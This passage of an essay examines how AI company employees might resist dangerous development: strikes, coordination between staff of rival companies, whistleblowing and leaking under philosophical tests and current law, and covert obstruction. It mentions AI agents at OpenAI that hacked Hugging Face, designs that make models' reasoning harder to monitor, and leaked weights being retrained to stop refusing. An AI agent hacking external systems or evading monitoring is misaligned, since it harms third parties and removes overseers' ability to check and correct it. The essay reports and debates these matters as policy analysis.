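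Political aims weaken this protection. In *There is no such thing as an illegal strike*, the legal scholar Diana Reddy writes that strike law favours the "economic" over the "political". After a policeman murdered George Floyd in 2020, bus drivers in Minneapolis refused to drive arrested protesters to jail. Reddy describes them as among the first workers to protest on the job against police violence. In her view, strikes are harder to protect than speech in a public square because they happen within a continuing economic relationship, which raises questions of property and contract.

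The Act also does not cover supervisors, or managers who help set company policy. It may therefore not protect many of the senior researchers a company would least like to lose, because they direct other people's work.

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where some of them occupied the office of the head of the cloud business. They were protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more within a week. The organisers put the total number of dismissals at about 50.

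Google said the protesters had obstructed colleagues and kept them out of parts of its offices. The organisers said the sit-ins were peaceful and that Google had fired some people who took no part. Dismissed employees filed a complaint with the labour board. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer need not take back workers who had seized its factory. That precedent favoured Google against the employees who occupied its offices, but it does not settle the case of anyone who was only standing nearby. The organisers won publicity, but Google kept the contract, and DeepMind staff were still protesting against it two years later.

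### Deals between staff of rival companies

In November 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that AI employees should organise without trying to become an official union. Two or more people acting together already count as concerted activity, and they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. He thinks a dozen top researchers who threatened to leave would get the company to negotiate without any legal help. They might ask for independent evaluators, fair treatment for colleagues the company accuses of leaking, and figures on how it divides its computing power.

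His boldest suggestion is that employee groups at rival companies coordinate. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model with a design that makes it harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will otherwise do it first. The OpenAI group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic used the design. If the answer was yes, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to fear falling behind the other. In an extreme case, he suggests, two unions could negotiate the beginnings of a pause and force it on their employers, and governments could later build it into a treaty.

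This is an answer to the problem that led employees to address *Pacing the Frontier* to a government, because American antitrust law gives workers more freedom to make agreements with each other than it gives rival companies.

That room is limited, however. The Supreme Court has held that antitrust law exempts a union as long as it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with businesses. In 1945 it ruled against an electricians' union in New York that had joined local manufacturers and contractors in shutting out competitors. Alexander recognises that a court might see his example as a tacit deal between the two chief executives. The executives most likely to give in to such a strike are those who secretly want a slowdown, but any sign that they had encouraged the strike would weaken its legal protection.

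He also isn't very worried about losing in court. He writes that the cases might not end before AGI arrives, that the publicity would help, and that any penalties would probably be weak. The last point is doubtful, since companies that win private antitrust suits can claim three times their losses. The employees would bear that risk, and those who don't expect AGI within a few years have less reason to take it.

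The link to working conditions is harder to establish. Alexander concedes that the end of the world would probably not count as a workplace issue, because it would damage everything else just as badly. He suggests organising around the automation of researchers' own jobs, which would count and might attract colleagues who don't worry about catastrophe. But people who join to protect their jobs may accept a good severance payment and let the training run go ahead.

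The two groups would also have to trust each other. Anthropic's employees could not honestly say what they would do about a particular design without learning something about OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI dismissed employees in October over an alleged leak about such a design. Neither group could easily check that the other company had kept to the deal. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could build the model anyway.

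Nobody knows how many people would join. Even *Pacing the Frontier*, which didn't ask its signatories to give anything up, attracted only a small minority of the staff at each company on its first day. Alexander's dozen would be a tiny fraction of those signatories, but they would have to be people whose absence would hold up training. If they were mostly safety researchers, the company could go on training its next model during the strike, with fewer people checking it.

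## Whistleblowing and leaking: telling outsiders

A strike fails if too few people join it, but one employee can tell outsiders about a danger on her own, without stopping work. She tells them what happens inside the company, and they decide what to do about it. Whether she is right to tell them depends mostly on what she reveals and to whom.

### Five kinds of disclosure

An employee could report the danger in confidence to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. These bodies can demand more documents and hear the managers' side before anything becomes public. Reporting this way doesn't always protect the whistleblower. Senator Chuck Grassley's office recounts in *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) that six whistleblowers gave the US Senate information about Meta for a hearing in September 2025, and that four of them stayed anonymous.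 In July 2026 Grassley asked Meta to respond to an allegation that it had since dismissed two of the four.

She could also talk to outside safety experts, such as those at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates incidents. METR cannot order a company to do anything, but its staff can tell her whether she has misread a result. Safety researchers at AI companies often talk to such organisations as part of their jobs, so it can be unclear when a conversation stops being authorised.

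An employee could speak publicly without giving confidential details, as Evan Hubinger did when he estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone. This breaks no promise of secrecy, but the public has to take her word for it, and the company can disagree.

Leaking documents to the press solves that problem. Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal research at Facebook in 2021 and gave them to the authorities and to the Wall Street Journal, and the company could hardly deny what its own staff had written. But a leaker loses control of the documents, because journalists decide which parts to print.

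Finally, she could release technical secrets or the model's weights. Unlike the other acts, this can give people the dangerous technology itself. Suppose an engineer fears that a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and she posts its weights online as proof. Amateurs can now download the model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the company can no longer monitor what they do or switch the model off. Publishing a training method has a slower effect. It helps rivals build similar models sooner, which speeds up the race she is protesting against.

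Releasing a model's weights reduces the danger that one company or government will have sole control of powerful AI, and an employee who mainly fears that outcome could give this as a reason to release them. But she would be exposing everyone else to the risk of misuse, and nobody could reverse her choice if she had weighed the two dangers wrongly. A regulator can also examine a model without its weights being made public.

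Telling the public about a danger can also help spread it. In 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was working on designs that would make its models harder to monitor. The article may have alerted the public to a real risk, but the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October deny leaking the story and say it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Rivals who learn that a competitor is trying something may try it too, even if the article doesn't explain how it works.

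### Three philosophical tests

Suppose an employee on an AI company's testing team knows that managers released a model after skipping a test of whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. No law required the test, and the company had never promised to run it or claimed to have done so, so the law doesn't help the employee.

The business ethicist Richard De George devised the best-known test for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. He had been writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was liable to catch fire in rear collisions, and he thought that Ford's engineers had not been obliged to go public. In his view an employee *may* go public if:

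1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
2. she has reported the threat to her immediate superior;
3. he did nothing effective, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if possible.

She *must* go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger;
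5. she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

A skipped test doesn't show that the model will harm anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models this capable would give an amateur serious help with biological weapons, and that the test catches 80% of those. Skipping the test then raises the chance of releasing a dangerous model unnoticed from 1% to 5%. De George's first condition isn't met if it requires harm to be certain or likely. If a serious risk is enough, that increase surely qualifies.

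She would still have to try her manager and then the board. This could take weeks, and the public is already using the model. But going to them sometimes works, and directors may know less than she thinks. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its release without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

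If the directors do nothing, De George's conditions permit her to speak but probably don't oblige her to. She may well meet the fifth condition, because the company could easily run the skipped test once people asked about it. She probably doesn't meet the fourth, because her emails can prove that managers skipped the test but can't prove that the model is dangerous. The test would have provided that proof. This is a weakness in De George's account when it is applied to AI, because a company could free its staff from any duty to warn the public by making sure that nobody finds out how dangerous its models are.

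Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, avoids this difficulty in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He noticed that De George's conditions don't fit some of the most admired whistleblowers. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After it exploded, he told the official inquiry what had happened the night before the launch. His testimony came too late to save the crew, so a duty to prevent their deaths could not have required it.

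Davis thinks that people like Boisjoly speak out to avoid being complicit in a wrong. On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and has a justified and true belief that it is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing to which her work will contribute unless she speaks.

This test gives a firmer answer. Exposing millions of people to a risk that the company chose not to measure is plausibly a serious wrong, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The employee works on the testing team, and customers trust the release partly because the company has such a team. So Davis would probably say that she has to speak out. But if another team had run the skipped test under a different name, she would have no such duty, and she may not be able to find out alone whether one did.

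Davis's account also has a gap. A payroll clerk who overheard the story contributed almost nothing to the release, so she isn't complicit and Davis's theory gives her no duty to speak, although she could prevent just as much harm. She might still have that duty on the ordinary ground that people should prevent great harm when they can do so with little sacrifice.

Neither test gives much guidance on breaking a promise of secrecy. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas describes the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism, because the leaker crosses a boundary without the authority to move it. She thinks it can still be justified if the leaker acts within suitable constraints and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about.

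Delmas was writing about governments, which can claim that voters gave them the right to keep some secrets. A company cannot, so in one respect leaking its secrets is easier to justify, but the employee signed a contract, which counts against leaking. The public has a strong interest in knowing that companies release models without testing whether they help people make weapons. It has no similar interest in the test questions or the answers that worried the testers, which might help somebody misuse the model. On Delmas's view, then, the employee could be justified in disclosing that the company skipped the test, with just enough evidence to support the claim. She could not justify posting the testing team's whole folder, let alone the weights.

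### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Everyone who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

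They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were no help with risks that were not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Nor did they trust companies to supervise themselves. They said that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. They asked companies to commit themselves to four principles:

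- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money that people have already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may discuss risks with the public and with those same bodies as long as they protect trade secrets;
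- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is much more demanding than the others. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid disclosing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. De George's third condition is similar. But under this principle, the employee would decide whether the process had failed. A manager could reasonably fear that any researcher who lost an argument about a release would decide that it had.

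Companies have met some of these requests. OpenAI had already released most former employees from exit agreements that forbade criticism. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism and said the company would not enforce those terms. Anthropic later promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Reports made through the companies' anonymous channels mostly go to the companies themselves, not to an independent organisation. If Andreas Kirsch is right that DeepMind's contracts still forbid public criticism, Google has not adopted even the first principle. No leading company has publicly accepted the fourth.

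Some readers thought the warnings lacked specifics. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton thought people who believed AI threatened humanity would take the letter as evidence that insiders agreed, while others would see more alarm without proof. He also pointed out that the signatories might have said so little because of the agreements they were protesting. Hagey's account of the test in India has since made Kokotajlo's complaint look better founded than it did when Newton wrote.

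### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead the team that sets out the company's arguments that its systems are safe, and she coined the word "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular.

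Korbak and Balesni had also worked on monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and people or other software can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. New designs may do more of it in a form nobody can read. Korbak says he warned for months that OpenAI was losing this ability to monitor its agents, and that he believes this is why he was dismissed.

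The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. People familiar with the matter told the paper that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said publicly that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and described their dismissals on X.

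Korbak wrote that managers told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said that the managers gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post). Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. His job at the time was to persuade other companies to commit to preserving monitorability. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Balesni consulted his managers, removed sensitive details from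 documents before sharing them, and believed that senior leaders supported the work.

OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

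OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement printed in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

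Much of this remains unproved. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, the policies or the further breach of trust, or said whether it told the three what that breach was. The researchers haven't shown that their warnings caused the dismissals. METR declined to comment. Astral Codex Ten, a commentator's blog, guesses that OpenAI most likely fired people close to the subject because it was angry about the leak to The Information.

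The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI refers to policies, while the researchers say that they kept to the "working norms of the time" and that the company was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Someone can break a written rule that her whole team has been ignoring. If that happened here, the researchers may have broken OpenAI's rules, as the company says, and may also be right that nobody would have dismissed them for it a month earlier.

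OpenAI's silence also fits either account. Mowshowitz accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish what it knows about former employees. But he distrusts its record, and he reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people inside OpenAI offered no comment. In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about poor security.

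The three researchers say that the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they wrote, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes a blunter post by Wang: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". There is no independent measure of this fear, but colleagues could feel it even if the researchers were guilty, because people who don't know what the offence was can't tell which of their own conversations are safe.

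OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without discussing the three. The three asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, honour its September promise to embed outside auditors, and keep its models monitorable. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A written rule about contacts with METR would be the easiest of these to check.

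Disputes like this are hard to settle partly because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive soon after she objected to a risky product. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues observe, almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, so it matters a great deal which side bears the burden of proof.

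### Whom the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal statutes protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, but New York also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. British law, which covers DeepMind's staff in London, protects disclosures about dangers to anyone's health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law.

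| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Must someone have broken a law? | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not for safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, but otherwise yes | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Has covered such reports since August 2026 | Yes, or someone must have defeated the purpose of the rules | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
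| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before the Senate, not law | No | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| US trade-secret immunity | In force since 2016 | Yes, or she must suspect it | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |

California's SB 53 lets anyone at a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the largest models, report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. The act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from misleading the public about catastrophic risks. So if the company in the worked case had promised the test in its framework, the employee could report a violation. Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can also report a danger when no law has been broken. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear how many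 people that includes.

They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological weapons, so the skipped test concerns a kind of danger the Act covers. But the employee would have to justify her belief without the test result, which is much the same problem she had meeting De George's criteria. LawAI worries that a threshold so hard to calculate will deter people from reporting anything.

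SB 53 also prohibits contracts that stop safety staff from making protected reports. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief the board every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages. Contractors have no protection, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is a serious omission, because companies often hire contractors to test their models.

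Under the Act, the warnings to managers about monitorability that Korbak describes might count as protected reports if he had reasonable cause to think the danger catastrophic. Talking to METR would not count, because METR is neither an authority nor part of the company.

**The European Union.** From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It presumes that a dismissal after a report was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. It also protects some people who go to the press, if the authorities have failed to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest.

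The directive is about breaches, so it helps only where the AI Act imposes a duty. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and later, so for now staff have less to report about those systems. But the Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them for systemic risks. A company that skipped the weapons test might therefore have broken European law after all, and an employee in Paris would have a much stronger position than a colleague in Texas.

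Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with members of both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, a breach of federal law, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Anyone who proved retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and a company could not make workers sign away these rights. The bill's list of who may receive a report does not include newspapers or outside safety experts.

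The danger standard is looser than California's and doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. But supporters of the bill dislike the words "failure to appropriately respond". AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) calls the phrase undefined and proposes to delete it, so that the danger itself would be enough. Under the current wording, the company that skipped the test could argue that it had not failed to respond to any danger, because without the test it did not know of one.

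Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley tried to speed up the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A separate House draft would also protect whistleblowers, but it would suspend state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on its final wording, the draft could suspend parts of SB 53.

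**Trade secrets.** An employee who is allowed to report a danger might still fear that her company will sue her for revealing its secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing her, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or safety organisations. It covers the worked case only if the employee suspects that the company broke a law.

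Anthropic's stock-market listing in November may give its staff another route. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of the securities regulator's rules, as Bloomberg Government notes in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A listed company that told investors it tested whether every model could help with weapons, and then skipped the test, might have misled them. The law could then protect an employee better for reporting the false statement than for reporting the danger itself.

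## Obstruction from within: the case for and against

An employee who reports a danger leaves the next step to a regulator or the public. If neither acts, she may be tempted to slow the work down herself while appearing to do her job. People who argue about obstruction often have different acts in mind, with one defending an engineer who stops working late and the other attacking one who corrupts a training run. It therefore helps to distinguish five grades of obstruction.

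| Grade | What she does | What she hides | Can others put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-to-rule | Exactly what her contract requires | Nothing, if she says so | Yes, by giving the rest to someone else |
| Withheld effort | Less than she could, or does it less well | Her reasons | Yes, once they notice |
| Concealed slowness | Works slowly and blames ordinary difficulties | Her reasons and her true pace | Partly, but the lost time is gone |
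| Deception of colleagues | Gives others false information on which they base their own work | The facts | Only if they find out what was false |
| Damage | Spoils data, code or systems | The act, and that she did it | Sometimes, at a cost |

An engineer can withhold effort without lying, but rarely for long. Staff at an AI company report on their progress constantly, and her manager will eventually ask why the work is late. She must then either refuse the work openly or invent an excuse.

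### The case for it

Suppose an employee believes that the next model could kill millions of people. She has complained to her managers, signed a letter and written to a regulator, and training continues. Some employees may be close to this position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, while others thought the problems could still be fixed.

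An employee who stays and obstructs keeps her post occupied, whereas the company will replace her if she resigns. The capabilities engineer in the invented example of resignation added 10 units of harm a year. Her resignation prevented 4.25 units in the first year and none in the second. If she stays and gets half as much done, she prevents 5 units every year.

Secrecy does not always make an act wrong, either. Most people admire those who lied to the police to hide Jews from the Nazis. A clerk who deliberately mislaid deportation orders would deserve more praise than one who resigned and let a keener clerk process them. If deceiving an employer can be right when lives depend on it, a defender of obstruction at an AI company only has to show that lives depend on it there.

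The best-known appeal to AI employees was much less careful. *OpenAI employees* appeared in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write, within days of OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Its author thought cancelling subscriptions would achieve little, because most of OpenAI's money comes from investors, who hope AI will replace workers. The author therefore urged staff to stop doing good work, and added that they could easily find another job if fired. The post's examples ranged from tolerating pointless meetings, which hardly anyone would call wrong, to pretending not to have noticed faults, which is dishonest. The author later admitted writing it quickly and asked readers whether to take it down.

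One of its supporters made a better argument, that OpenAI had broken its word first. People had joined a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity, but it then built a for-profit business and took on military work. The supporter compared this to a repeated game in which one player keeps cheating, and said that Altman deserved the same treatment in return.

This argument is stronger for someone hired in 2016 than for someone hired in 2026, who knew what the company had become. Contract law also suggests a limit. If one side seriously breaks a contract, the other may end it, or carry on and claim compensation, but may not keep collecting the benefits while secretly failing to do its own part. Also, most of the people an obstructing engineer deceives are colleagues who broke no promise to her.

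The idea of obstructing from within returned after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. One person suggested that quietly undermining bad work might achieve more than loudly refusing it, but admitted to lacking the nerve. They added that those who did it might have to keep their motives secret for life to avoid discrediting the cause. Another urged staff to slow progress inconspicuously and stay until the company fired them, citing Mario Savio, the student leader who told a crowd at Berkeley in 1964 to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. But Savio was calling for a public sit-in, where police arrested about 800 people. When a reader replied that employees should refuse harmful work openly instead, the person who had cited Savio largely agreed.

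### Delmas on uncivil disobedience

Candice Delmas offers the most developed philosophical defence of secret resistance, though she writes mainly about unjust societies, not companies. Rawls required civil disobedience to be open and nonviolent, and Delmas notes that people have come to expect decorum as well. She calls covert, evasive, violent or offensive acts uncivil, and thinks they are sometimes permissible and sometimes a duty.

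A review of Candice Delmas's book *A Duty to Resist* gives the example of people who helped runaway slaves reach the free states or Canada. They had to evade the law in secret, because announcing what they were doing would have defeated the purpose. Delmas counts slowdowns as a form of resistance. Northeastern University's summary of the book, also titled *A Duty to Resist*, includes some sabotage among the acts that can be justified, but it also states that "principle alone does not justify lawbreaking".

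Delmas builds her case from principles that philosophers have used to explain why people should obey the law. Two of them bear on AI employees, and one is fairness. People who take part in a harmful arrangement and benefit from it should stop doing so. If leaving would be too great a sacrifice, or if the arrangement needs insiders to reform it, they should resist from within. A well-paid researcher can usually afford to leave, so to justify staying to resist, she would have to argue that reform needs insiders.

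The other is the duty to rescue people from evident danger of severe harm when the rescuer's own risk isn't excessive. An AI catastrophe would be severe, but experts disagree about how likely it is, so the danger is hardly evident. Slavery was a wrong that was already happening, whereas an engineer who fears that people will lose control of AI is acting on a prediction.

The reviewer raises another difficulty about people who resist on behalf of others. Victims who decide to fight can say with authority that the time has come, but there is more room for doubt when someone else starts the fight for them. The runaway slaves wanted help, but nobody has asked the engineer to slow AI down in secret, and some of the people she means to protect may be hoping for the medicines it could produce.

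NU Political Review's *All About Incivility* (2019), an interview with Delmas, argues that uncivil disobedience can do things that civil disobedience cannot, such as call a society's bluff about the values it professes. An anonymous leak could do this to an AI company, but secretly working slowly could not, because the public would never know that anyone had objected.

### What the critics say

Most of the people who answered the March post were hostile to it, including some who think that OpenAI is endangering everyone. They objected mainly to the dishonesty. One suggested that every contract includes an unwritten promise by each side not to use the agreement to harm the other. The post's defenders answered that an employee sells particular work, not devotion to the chief executive's goals. One pointed out that good engineers accept promotions to management jobs they do less well, and nobody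 calls them dishonourable. This is a fair defence of doing less, but it does not excuse lying about it.

The critics also said that an employee who can leave has no excuse for deceiving her colleagues. The clerk with the deportation orders could leave too, so the option of resigning can't settle every case. But an engineer who only wants to avoid taking part in the work can refuse it or resign without deceiving anyone. She has to lie only if she also wants to reduce what everyone else at the company gets done.

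A betrayal that becomes known also damages every later agreement. One commenter once considered taking a job at OpenAI in order to do it badly, and found it a close decision. But he said he would not turn on an employer he had joined in good faith unless he was far more certain that the fate of the world depended on it. After such a betrayal, everyone who dealt with him would have to wonder whether he might turn on them too, and he would begin to wonder himself.

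If she were discovered, other worried employees would lose influence too. Suppose 20 of them remain at the engineer's company and each prevents one unit of harm a year by influencing decisions. If managers discovered her obstruction and trusted these employees half as much from then on, the employees would prevent 10 fewer units a year. An even chance of discovery would therefore cancel the 5 units she prevents in a year. She might not stay hidden for long. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had used its internal AI models to identify an engineer who had allegedly hidden a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. Nobody has accused him of sabotage, but the company could use similar tools to look for it.

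Several critics thought that obstruction at OpenAI would simply help its rivals, perhaps including some that care less about safety. A defender replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were far ahead of everyone else. If an organiser banned two of the three fastest runners from a race, he argued, the race would take longer and the remaining leader would feel less pressure to hurry. This is plausible if the leaders stay ahead. But the gain depends on which company remains in front, which an engineer inside OpenAI can't control. It also depends on many people obstructing. If only a few do, as one reader expected, the company becomes less careful and attentive without slowing down much.

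Bad work at an AI company can cause the disaster that the obstructing employee fears. The fault an engineer ignores may be in the software that contains a model during testing, and weaker security makes the weights easier to steal. One commenter called deliberately poor work on alignment "literally one of the worst things one could do". Obstruction that affects only capabilities is also harmful, because if researchers conceal what a method can do, the people who plan safety work and regulation will think they have more time than they do. A corrupted training run might also produce a model that fails in ways nobody tested for, and the managers who decide whether to release it won't know the run was corrupted.

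Some critics still allowed work-to-rule. One distinguished it from dishonest sabotage and thought it probably justified if the employer is evil, since few employees try to maximise their employer's profits anyway. This critic also accepted foot-dragging that needs no outright lie, but considered anything beyond that dubious in OpenAI's case. Work-to-rule is the easiest form of obstruction to defend because employees withdraw only unpaid extra work. That also limits its effect, although many AI researchers work such long hours that a whole team could delay a model by keeping to its contracts. An open, collective work-to-rule is industrial action and avoids most of the objections to secrecy.

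### Did Heisenberg hold back the German bomb?

Defenders of quiet obstruction sometimes cite the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who helped lead Germany's wartime research on nuclear fission. In June 1942 he told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but would take years. Speer recalled that the physicists asked for surprisingly little money. He concluded that a bomb would not affect the war, and Germany never came close to building one.

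In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk suggested in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* that German physicists had held back from building an atomic bomb for moral reasons. Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg had killed the project from within. Heisenberg himself claimed less, writing in 1947 that circumstances had spared the German physicists from having to decide whether to make atomic bombs.

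There is strong evidence against Powers's account. Heisenberg visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and later suggested that he had hoped physicists on both sides might agree not to build the bomb. In letters that Bohr drafted but never sent, which his archive released in 2002, Bohr remembered Heisenberg giving him the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. The historian Mark Walker instead attributes the project's failure to the German army's decision early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to matter and would need too much of the country's industry.

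After the war the British held Heisenberg and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded them. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it, and he greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. About a week later he gave the others a lecture with a much better estimate. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose took the first estimate as proof that Heisenberg had never understood the bomb and so could not have been withholding that knowledge. Powers's supporters answer that a man who could work it out in a week might have done so during the war if he had wanted to.

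On the evening of the news, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, replied, "I don't believe that, but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Max von Laue, another of the ten, later wrote that his colleagues had worked out this version of events in conversations at Farm Hall, and that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view.

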